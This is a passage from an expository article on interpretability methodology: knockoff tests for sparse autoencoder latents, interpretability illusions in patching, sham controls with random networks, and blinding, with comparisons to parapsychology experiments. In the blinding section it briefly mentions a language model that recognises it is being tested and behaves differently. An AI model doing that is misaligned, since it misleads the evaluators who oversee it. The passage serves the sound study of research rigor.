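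Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They counted all connections equally, so some of the circuits they found unstable may have a stable core and changing peripheral connections.

### Fake latents as a yardstick

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false-discovery rate for SAE latents by giving each latent a fake twin, called a knockoff. The procedure was as follows:

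1. Take the 512 most active latents from an SAE with 32,768, trained on the small model Pythia-70M, and record their activity on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.
2. For each latent, generate an artificial column of numbers that has the same correlations with the other latents. Do this without using the labels.
3. Train one classifier to predict the labels from all 1,024 columns.
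4. For each latent, compute $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, the size of its own weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

If a latent tells the classifier nothing about sentiment that the other latents do not, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones lie above $t$. Enkhbayar chose the smallest $t$ for which

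$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

This gave a threshold of 0.158, with 129 latents above it (and so at most 11 below −0.158).

The idea is good, but Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the remaining 75 per cent represent noise or spurious correlations. The test was about sentiment in film reviews, so a latent for legal language would fail it however well it tracked legal language. Enkhbayar also describes the latents with strongly negative $W_j$ as misleading, but useless latents should produce some negative values by chance, and the method depends on this. The guarantee rests on an approximation, because he generated the knockoffs as if the latents followed a bell curve, while real latents are zero most of the time and never negative.

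Even a perfect version of the test would not rule out confounds. If the positive reviews in the sample happened to mention actors more often than the negative ones, a latent for actors' names would correctly pass, because it would predict the labels. But the researcher would be wrong to call it a sentiment feature.

### A neuron that changed its meaning

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that falls between chance and confounding. In BERT, an early language model from Google, one neuron seemed to represent song titles, judging by the sentences that activated it most, but the pattern did not hold in other collections of text. The neurons Bolukbasi and colleagues examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023).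 Combinations of neurons had the same problem, so studying directions instead of single neurons does not solve it.

Selection contributes to the illusion, because a handful of sentences chosen from thousands will often have something in common. But Bolukbasi and colleagues trace it to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the narrow range of English in each dataset. Sentences from the same dataset clustered in BERT's activation space, clearly enough for a simple classifier to tell which dataset a sentence came from. The sentences that most activate a neuron can therefore share a theme that comes from their dataset.

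A fresh sample from the same dataset would probably show the same theme again, and the researcher would take this as confirmation. Only a test on a different kind of text would reveal the problem. The method sometimes works, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found some directions whose meaning held across datasets.

### Leaky cards

Parapsychologists had met a clear case of this confound decades earlier. In some early card-guessing tests, the subject and the experimenter sat at the same table while the experimenter looked at the cards, so even a whisper could give away the answer. Some early packs were printed on paper so thin that the symbols showed through the back. Parapsychologists call this sensory leakage, and critics later suspected it in the ganzfeld experiments too. It need not involve cheating, since people can use such cues without noticing.

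A small leak is enough. Suppose that a subject can see the symbol on one card in twenty and guesses the rest. With five symbols, the hit rate is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.24$ instead of 0.20, or six hits per pack of 25 instead of five. After $n$ cards, the expected distance from chance, measured in standard errors, is

$$z = \frac{(0.24 - 0.20)\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{10}$$

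After four packs $z$ is 1, which nobody would notice. After 100 packs it is 5, and luck would produce a score that high about once in 3.5 million attempts. After 400 packs it is 10. The extra cards strengthen the evidence against luck, but the subject has no psychic ability at any point and the leak never grows.

If 100 people with no ability and no leak each guess 100 cards, the luckiest should get about 30 right, which is 2.5 standard errors above chance. On a second test, that person's expected score is 20. Repeating an experiment therefore weakens the evidence for a chance pattern, but it makes a result caused by a confound look more convincing. Putting up a screen or moving the subject to another building would expose the leak.

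### Information a network holds but does not use

Like a leaky pack of cards, a probe can produce a real signal that researchers attribute to the wrong cause. Suppose a probe picks out legal passages with 90 per cent accuracy. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points on 100 test passages and about 0.6 on 10,000. The larger test makes it nearly certain that the activations contain information about legal language, but it provides no further evidence that the network uses this information.

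A network can easily hold information that it does not need. Each token enters as a vector that identifies the word, and much of that vector may survive through many layers. A probe can then identify legal text by detecting words such as "plaintiff" or "statute", even if the network never distinguishes legal text from other text. Ravichander and colleagues, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the network's task does not require.

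One remedy is to erase the information and see whether the network's behavior changes. Patching relies on the same idea, since a patch that changes the answer seems to show that the network was using what the researcher replaced.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this inference can fail. The trouble arises when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the activations of one component on two inputs, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

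$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a suitable $v$. DAS adjusts the direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as intended.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. From a number $x$ it computes three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and then the output $y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The value $h_1$ also copies the input, but it is disconnected, because the network multiplies it by zero. The value $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input but would affect the output if it changed.

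Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which does not involve $h_3$ at all:

1. The hidden values are $(5, 0, 5)$ for the first input and $(1, 0, 1)$ for the second.
2. Along $v$, the two differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$.
3. The patch adds this amount of $v$, which is $(2, 2, 0)$, to the second set of values and gives $(3, 2, 1)$.
4. The output is $0 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$.

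Patching $h_3$ would have given exactly the same output, but here $h_3$ still holds 1. The disconnected $h_1$ supplied the difference between the inputs, and the dormant $h_2$ carried it to the output. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores its input in $v$. A probe on $h_1$ would be misleading for part of the same reason, since it would read $x$ perfectly from a value that doesn't affect the output.

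Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues' circuit depends on information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for this information in the layer 8 MLP, a block of neurons that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. An MLP has many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 neurons but passes only 768 numbers to the rest of the network, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect outside the MLP.

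For comparison, they ran DAS on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed on average. A patch that removed 100 per cent would leave the model with no preference between the two names.

| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
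| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, the three patches roughly agree. In the MLP, patching one direction has a large effect, while patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly helps the model get the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminates most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues had tested the direction on names, objects and sentence templates that DAS had not seen in training, so it was not a chance pattern. The effect was real and repeatable, but it came through a route that the model normally hardly uses.

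They expect such directions to be common. If two parts of a network communicate through the residual stream, any MLP between them will probably contain one, whatever that MLP does. They could even find one with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

### The reply, and how well it holds up

Wu, Geiger and other researchers who had developed DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accept that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion", because they think these directions are part of how networks represent information and that a good method should find them.

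Wu and colleagues begin with the tiny network and the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, which picks out $h_3$ and is considered correct by both sides. It splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which has no effect on the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. Because removing the disconnected part destroys most of the effect, the test that Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2 would reject the correct direction.

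This result depends on scaling. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter. If one stretches it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the patched values are $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, the output is 5, and the correct direction passes. Wu and colleagues mistakenly state in a footnote that stretching would make the problem worse. But the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes, because removing its disconnected part and stretching the rest leaves the same vector. With or without stretching, the test does not distinguish the right direction from the wrong one in this network. Wu and colleagues are therefore correct that the test is not enough by itself, though their example does not show this in the way they intended. In GPT-2, 768 dimensions remain after the disconnected ones are removed, so the test can distinguish more directions.

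Wu and colleagues next object that the effect in GPT-2 was weak. The patch along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In other work with DAS they see success rates of around 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several components usually share a job in GPT-2, so a component matters if patching it removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, even if that patch alone rarely changes the answer. On average the patch cut the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 or 7 to 1. That is a substantial effect for a single direction, and a researcher who ranked components by this measure could well have added the MLP to the circuit.

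Wu and colleagues are more convincing about another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that make a larger model, GPT-2 XL, swap one fact for another, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained a direction on each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A search that flexible could succeed almost anywhere, and the resulting direction would probably not work for any other fact. This result could therefore be a chance pattern, a problem the experiment on names avoided.

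The disagreement over the word "illusion" is about which claim the patch is supposed to support. The patch proves that changing the activations along $v$ changes the answer, but the result for the whole layer counts heavily against the claim that GPT-2 normally uses $v$ to keep track of the names. Makelov and colleagues concede that GPT-2 might still use $v$ if the MLP contains two directions that both carry the information but cancel each other, so that patching the whole layer shows no effect. They consider this unlikely, because the same cancellation would have to occur in every MLP between two communicating parts of a network, and because the directions appear even with random weights. Their argument seems right. Lamsiyah and colleagues also treat a later version of the result as a genuine counterexample, in which a successful edit fails to identify the model's own mechanism.

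Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, has since worked on a paper that takes the concern seriously. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed that several common interventions, including DAS, push activations outside the range the network normally produces. They call this harmless when the difference does not affect later layers, and pernicious when it opens a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in ways the experimenter does not notice. In their view, whether a given case is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

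Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to measure how often hidden pathways mislead researchers. They planted pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, then ran DAS. On a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", 81 to 100 per cent of the successful patches worked mainly through a planted pathway, at least when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range. Gradient descent had converged on the planted pathway instead of the model's own mechanism. On subject-verb agreement, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share was lower and varied widely between models.

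In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem. At most 0.8 per cent of successful standard patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception came when they barred DAS from both the direction it had originally found and the main directions of variation in the activations. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of the successes on subject-verb agreement then looked suspicious.

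The low figure for standard patches is encouraging, but the check behind it caught at most 2.6 per cent of planted pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range and were unusual only in their combination of values. Liu and Chen also patched only the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected the problem to be less common, so the 0.8 per cent figure may not hold for directions that DAS finds inside an MLP.

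## Controls in which the claimed effect cannot exist

Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed GPT-2's answers even in an MLP whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Such an MLP has learned nothing about names, so a direction found there cannot be part of how the model tracks them. This was a sham control, in which researchers run the full procedure where the claimed effect cannot exist. Surgeons do the same when they test an operation by giving some patients the anaesthetic and the incision but not the repair.

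A measured effect is the sum of the claimed effect $\theta$, other real causes $b$ and noise $\varepsilon$. A good sham sets $\theta$ to zero and leaves $b$ alone, so subtracting the sham result from the real one gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{real}} - \hat\theta_{\text{sham}} = (\theta + b + \varepsilon_1) - (b + \varepsilon_2) = \theta + \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$$

Taking the difference between the two runs removes the confound even if nobody knows what it is, but adds noise. With equal sample sizes, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either run.

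Parapsychologists have usually compared their results with theoretical chance instead, such as 20 per cent for a pack with five symbols. This needs no second run, but it assumes that $b$ is zero, which is wrong if the symbols show through the cards. With an ordinary control group, the claimed effect may be present in both groups. Bem used non-erotic pictures as a control, but people who could sense the future might sense those pictures too.

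The subtraction fails if the sham also changes $b$. Suppose a researcher checks a leaky pack of cards by having a computer guess in the subject's place. The computer has no psychic powers, but it also can't see the cards, so it would score 20 per cent and the pack would seem sound.

### Bem's experiment without the guesser

Jan Walleczek and Nikolaus von Stillfried developed the advanced meta-experimental protocol, a method built around sham runs. In 2019 they published a test of an experiment by the parapsychologist Dean Radin, who had reported that people focusing their minds on light passing through two slits could change the pattern it made. Sham runs with no observer also produced a statistically significant effect. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) write in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* that the protocol has helped reveal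 how easily researchers could have mistaken false positives for real effects in earlier publications.

The protocol tests for three kinds of systematic error. The first is a bias in the whole procedure that is present whatever the condition, such as one caused by a faulty statistical analysis. The second is a bias introduced by repeating sessions with the same person. The third is a hidden effect of the control condition that competes with the real effect and conceals it. Walleczek and colleagues concentrated on the first kind in their 2025 project.

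They repeated Bem's curtain experiment online with 26,483 people, building on the software and analyses of Kekecs's Transparent Psi Project. Half the pictures were erotic. The team added shams of two types, and in one set of runs combined them:

- A random number generator made the guesses, with no person present.
- A person made the guesses, but on some trials the screen stayed grey even after a correct guess, so there was no picture to foresee.

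Study 1 had 37,836 erotic trials in its standard sessions, enough to detect a true hit rate of 51 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. People's actual hit rate was 49.48 per cent. In separate sessions that included the grey-screen trials, they scored 50.10 per cent on erotic trials and 50.09 per cent on the matching sham trials. These results did not support Bem's effect. In the three sham runs without people, the generator's hit rate was between 49.93 and 50.16 per cent.

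The team then noticed that 49.48 per cent was rather low. Their preregistration ruled out exploratory analyses, but they ran one anyway, reasoning that the data were public and somebody else would do it if they did not. A two-sided test gave p = 0.042. They ran this test on six conditions, and when there is no real effect, six independent tests produce at least one p-value that low about 23 per cent of the time. The team decided to test the result on new participants before publishing it.

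They preregistered the two-sided test for Study 2, which had 127,000 erotic trials, and the reversed effect appeared again, with a hit rate of 49.65 per cent (p = 0.013). Study 3 was larger still, and the effect disappeared, with a hit rate of 50.07 per cent (p = 0.496).

| Study | Erotic trials | People | Random generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard sessions) | 37,836 | 49.48% | 49.98% |
| 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% | 50.17% |
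| 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% | 49.83% |

None of the generator's scores differed significantly from 50 per cent, though in Study 3 its score was further from chance than the people's. Across all 420,472 erotic trials, including those from the mixed sessions of Study 1, people scored about 49.89 per cent, an unremarkable 1.4 standard errors below chance.

### What the sham runs could detect

If a scoring error had caused the odd result by lowering every hit rate by 0.35 points, it would probably have shown up in the Study 2 sham, whose 95 per cent interval runs from about 49.9 to 50.4 per cent. But the team ran this sham after the participants had finished, so it could have missed a fault that affected the server only during the main experiment. In Study 3, the team ran the sham and the main experiment at the same time.

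Walleczek and colleagues also present the generator runs as a way to detect something like a biased coin. This is doubtful. If the computer puts the picture on the left with probability $r$, a guesser who chooses sides at random will be right with probability

$$\tfrac12 r + \tfrac12 (1 - r) = \tfrac12$$

whatever $r$ is. People do not choose at random. If the computer favoured the left 60 per cent of the time and people chose it 55 per cent of the time, they would score $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.45$, or 51 per cent, without any psychic ability. The same limit applies to Bem's own simulations, in which random numbers replaced the students.

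Walleczek and colleagues checked the targets separately and found no preference for either side. A subtler pattern, such as a tendency to alternate, could still match people's guessing habits. The grey-screen trials are a better sham for detecting such a match because real people make the guesses, but the team used them only in Study 1. Researchers could also score each person's guesses against the targets drawn for somebody else, which would keep the habits and remove anything to foresee.

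In Study 2, people scored 49.83 per cent on the neutral pictures. The gap between that and their score on the erotic pictures is smaller than its standard error, so there is little reason to think the type of picture mattered. The most likely explanation is luck. Walleczek and colleagues also lean towards a conventional explanation, although they classify the result as an "unidentified laboratory phenomenon". Precognition could explain Study 2 if people used it to avoid the erotic pictures, but explaining Study 3 would then require something like the experimenter influence that Rabeyron proposes, which could explain any result.

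The best reason to discount the reversed effect came from the fresh data in Study 3, not from a sham. A single sham run is little help in judging whether a particular result was lucky, because the chance pattern behind a lucky result is in the real data. Researchers can use shams to estimate how often a procedure produces lucky results only if they repeat the shams many times, which is much easier with neural networks than with people.

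### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Interpretability researchers have run sham controls since at least 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which colour the pixels of a photograph by how much each one seems to matter to an image classifier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that the maps could still look plausible after Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifiers' weights with random numbers. A map can therefore outline a bird without reflecting anything the network has learned about birds, just as edge-detection software can outline one without any training.

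Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of them:

- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the network
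- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model, but with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never entered as the same vector twice

For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The random models' scores were much closer to the trained model's than to the noise version's. From the scores alone, a researcher could not have reliably told which networks had learned anything. Standard measures of SAE quality, such as how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, showed broadly the same pattern.

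This is strong evidence that a high auto-interpretability score is not enough to conclude that the network learned the feature. The descriptions may still be true. A latent in a random network may really be active on the word "plaintiff", because every occurrence of the word enters the network as the same vector, and even a random layer processes the same input the same way each time.

Heap and colleagues make the point with a simple model. Suppose that the input $x$ is a sum of a few active features from a large set, plus noise, so that $x = As + e$. Each column of $A$ is a feature's direction, and most entries of $s$ are zero. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ gives

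$$Wx = (WA)s + We$$

Each feature now has a new direction, but the same few features are active. An SAE could therefore find sparse structure that came from the text and that the network only preserved. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks may strengthen this structure or add new sparse structure, and they leave open which process matters more.

The noise version is thus a sham control for a different claim. It removes the link between a word and its vector, so no latent should track the text. The other versions keep this link but remove what the network learned, except that one keeps its trained embeddings.

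Trained and random networks did differ in how complex their latents were. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activity over the vocabulary,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $t$, among the passages that activate it most. A latent active only on "plaintiff" has an entropy of zero, and one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of three bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. In random models it tended to stay lower. Training had changed what the SAEs found, but the auto-interpretability score measured something else. A description such as "the word plaintiff" is easy to write and to check, so simple latents can earn high scores.

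Heap and colleagues have since moved their paper's emphasis from SAEs to the scores, changing its title from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder $W$, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder $D$, whose columns are the latents' directions. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

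- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights largely determine what activates each latent, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the directions.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

If SAEs work by discovering the network's features, the restricted versions should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues report in their abstract that the restricted versions match ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen-decoder version, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen one. The table gives each version's results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B,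 an open model from Google.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For probing, the researchers train a classifier on the activity of the one latent that best separates, say, positive reviews from negative ones. Guessing scores 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the SAE with a frozen decoder keeps about 87 per cent of the trained SAE's advantage, and the one with a frozen encoder keeps about 62 per cent.

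Part of the reason is the number of latents to choose from. In the 2,304-dimensional activation space, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given direction. But this SAE has 73,728 latents, and the best of that many random directions should reach about 0.09. Someone who picks the best latent for each concept will therefore find a passable one even if the SAE learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues also helped the frozen decoder by drawing its random directions to match the way real activations vary. With directions drawn evenly from all possibilities, its probing score was 0.67.

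The editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave others alone. The researchers take latent values from "Tokyo" and insert them at "Paris". Ideally, the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one of the frozen SAEs explained none of the variance in the activations and did no better than guessing on the probing test, but it scored 0.485 for editing.

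The frozen decoder's score exceeded 0.5 by about a quarter as much as the trained SAE's did. Only the soft-frozen SAE matched the trained SAE. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53, so there was almost no advantage for a baseline to match.

### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, which is a lot of room in a space with thousands of dimensions. Let $d$ be a latent's starting direction and $f$ a real feature at right angles to it. The SAE may move the latent to

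$$v = 0.8\,d + 0.6\,f$$

This vector has length 1, stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any latent being able to align completely with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, but a latent can still reach a similarity of 0.6.

They also tried tighter limits. With the limit at 0.95, a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a similarity of at most 0.31 with it. The probing score still fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so the latents' freedom to move does not seem to explain much of the result.

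The choice of 0.8 also makes the baseline a weak control, because the baseline may end up as a slightly restricted copy of the SAE it is supposed to test. Korznikov and colleagues chose the value after watching an ordinary SAE train. That SAE made most of its progress in the first tenth of training, while its directions stayed fairly close to where they had started, and the baseline was designed to imitate this. But if ordinary SAEs make most of their progress with directions that have barely moved, those directions may depend more on the random start than users assume. The frozen decoder avoids the ambiguity because its directions cannot move at all.

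Korznikov and colleagues show more directly that SAEs can fail, using a test with a known answer. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. When all the directions were equally common, two popular designs explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three directions. When some directions were much more common than others, the two designs explained 71 per cent of the variance and recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. An older design, TopK, did much better on the artificial data. But on Gemma its frozen versions were still competitive with the trained one, so the standard scores did not reflect whatever advantage it had.

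### Are the scores at fault?

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In a later version, they described their findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The narrower conclusion fits their data better. If an ordinary SAE and a partly random one get the same score, the ordinary one may have learned nothing useful, or the score may not measure what it learned.

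The auto-interpretability score gives some reason to suspect the second. Korznikov and colleagues used detection scoring, in which GPT-4o-mini sorted 100 passages for each latent, half that activated it and half random passages that did not. Random passages make this task easy even when the description is too broad. Suppose a latent is active only on contracts, but its description is "formal prose". If two of the 50 random passages are formal, a scorer that follows the description exactly will wrongly accept those two and get 98 out of 100 right. If the random passages were replaced with scientific abstracts, the same scorer would wrongly accept all 50 and get only 50 out of 100 right. With random passages, the soft-frozen SAE got a mean score of 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

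"Match" is also too strong for many of the other comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE three times and tested whether the ordinary version did better than each frozen one. The ordinary version explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons showed no significant advantage, but with only three runs per SAE, they are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

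In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests. Chanin checked how much each test's score changes when the same SAE is retested with a different random seed, whether the score agrees with the right answer on artificial data, and whether it can distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two tests, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, did so badly that Chanin advises against using them. The others were noisier and less able to distinguish SAEs than researchers had assumed. A variant of the probing test was the most reliable, but even it ranked versions of the same SAE design poorly.

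A noisy test makes it hard to show whether an SAE beats its sham, so the small gaps that Korznikov and colleagues found are poor evidence that SAEs find no real features. But because the gaps are small, anyone who cites these scores as evidence of real features should also report the scores of the frozen versions. This isn't a large burden, since training one SAE took about 12 hours on a single processor. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data, repeating the runs where possible, and reading the gap on each measure separately instead of declaring an overall pass or failure.

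### A test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test that works for probes, circuits and most other methods:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Make a network with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Repeat the whole procedure on it, including training a new probe, and record the score.
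4. Do this for $B$ random networks in all, which gives the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
5. Calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : T_i \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Both counts include the trained network. If it were no different from the random ones, each of the 101 networks would be equally likely to rank first, and this calculation would give a false positive no more often than the chosen threshold allows.

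The number of random networks limits how small the p-value can be. With 20, the minimum is 1/21, just under 0.05, which is enough for a single test. But a researcher who tests all 12 layers of the language model BERT with a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random networks.

At every layer of BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing. But they were not significantly better than probes on random versions of the network at any layer, though the later layers showed a rising trend. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat the random versions only in the middle layers, and by a much smaller margin than they beat the usual baseline.

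The researchers also probed the small model Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places, given only their names. Gurnee and Tegmark had interpreted probes of this kind as evidence that language models contain a map of the world. From the embeddings alone, the probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. When the researchers kept the embeddings but randomised the later layers, this fell to about 38 per cent by the last layer. In the trained network it rose slightly, and the probe did clearly better on the final layers than on the random ones. The network had therefore learned something about geography beyond its embeddings, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

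BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite the result on film reviews. Words such as "excellent" and "awful" reveal the sentiment of many reviews, and a random network preserves the identity of the words, so it is a hard baseline to beat on this task. A fairer test might use reviews in which the individual words mislead, as in "hardly the masterpiece its admirers promised".

### Choosing what to randomise

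The right sham depends on the claim. One option is to rotate the activations, replacing each $h$ with $Qh$ for a random rotation $Q$. This is useless for testing a linear probe, because a new probe can rotate its weights in the same way and get exactly the same answers:

$$(Qw) \cdot (Qh) = w \cdot h$$

But the rotation is a good sham control for the claim that single neurons have special meanings. It mixes the neurons together and preserves all the information, so if the rotated entries look as meaningful as the original ones, the original neurons had no special meaning.

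Shuffling the labels tests for errors in the procedure. A probe trained on reviews with randomly assigned labels should do no better than guessing on new reviews, so if it seems to do better, the procedure probably has an error. But a probe on a random network would easily pass this test if the real labels can be read from the words. Researchers can randomise a single layer to find out what it contributes, and use copies of the network saved partway through training to find out when a feature emerged.

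The sham should also resemble the original in everything that the claim is not about, so Heap and colleagues matched the mean and variance of each weight matrix to those in the trained model. SAEs for models at the start of training differed more from the trained models' SAEs than the matched models' SAEs did, especially in the overall size of the latents' activity. They suspect that this is because training changes the scale of a network's weights. Without the matched models, it would have been easy to attribute the difference to learned features.

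*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that comparison with even a well-matched random network is a weak test. A trained language model differs from a random one in almost every respect, so many wrong descriptions of it will pass. The label "legal language" could pass even if the latent responds to formal prose in general. To tell the two descriptions apart, a researcher needs passages that fit only one of them, such as a chemistry paper and a tenant's angry post about an eviction notice.

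## Blinding: hiding the answer from the person who judges

Testing a latent on a chemistry paper and a tenant's angry post can help show whether it responds to "legal language" or "formal prose", but only if somebody reads the results fairly. Suppose the latent is weakly active on the tenant's post. A researcher who hopes it is a legal latent may count this as a success, while one who doubts it may call it noise, without either being dishonest. Blinding means withholding information that could sway people, such as which answer would confirm the hypothesis.

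### Subject, experimenter, judge and analyst

People in four roles can bias an experiment's result by knowing too much, each in a different way. In a small study, one researcher may fill several of these roles.

| Who is blind | What they don't know | Bias this removes | Equivalent for a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Which condition they are in | Responses that follow their own expectations | Give a chat model no sign that it is in a test |
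| Experimenter | The right answer, while dealing with the subject | Accidental cues and unequal treatment | Let a script pick the test passages |
| Judge | Which verdict would count as a success | Generous reading of unclear responses | Have someone match latents to descriptions without knowing the pairs |
| Analyst | How each choice changes the result | Preferring the analysis that gives the hoped-for answer | Fix the metric and cutoff while the components' names are scrambled |

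Bem's Experiment 9 had an unblinded judge, the experimenter who interpreted the misspelt words.

Blinding the subject matters least in interpretability, since a network with fixed weights produces the same activations whatever the researcher hopes. The exception is a language model that recognises it is being tested and behaves differently because of it. People or language models fill the other three roles, and both can be biased by what they know.

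Blinding removes only the errors that come from what somebody knows. If a latent for formal prose is active on every legal passage in the test, a blind judge will still confirm the label "legal language".

### From mesmerism to card guessing

Some of the first blind experiments tested claims that would now count as paranormal. In 1784 a French royal commission led by Benjamin Franklin investigated "animal magnetism", an invisible fluid with which the physician Franz Mesmer and his followers claimed to cure illness. The commissioners blindfolded patients, who felt the effects when they believed someone was magnetising them, whether or not anyone was.

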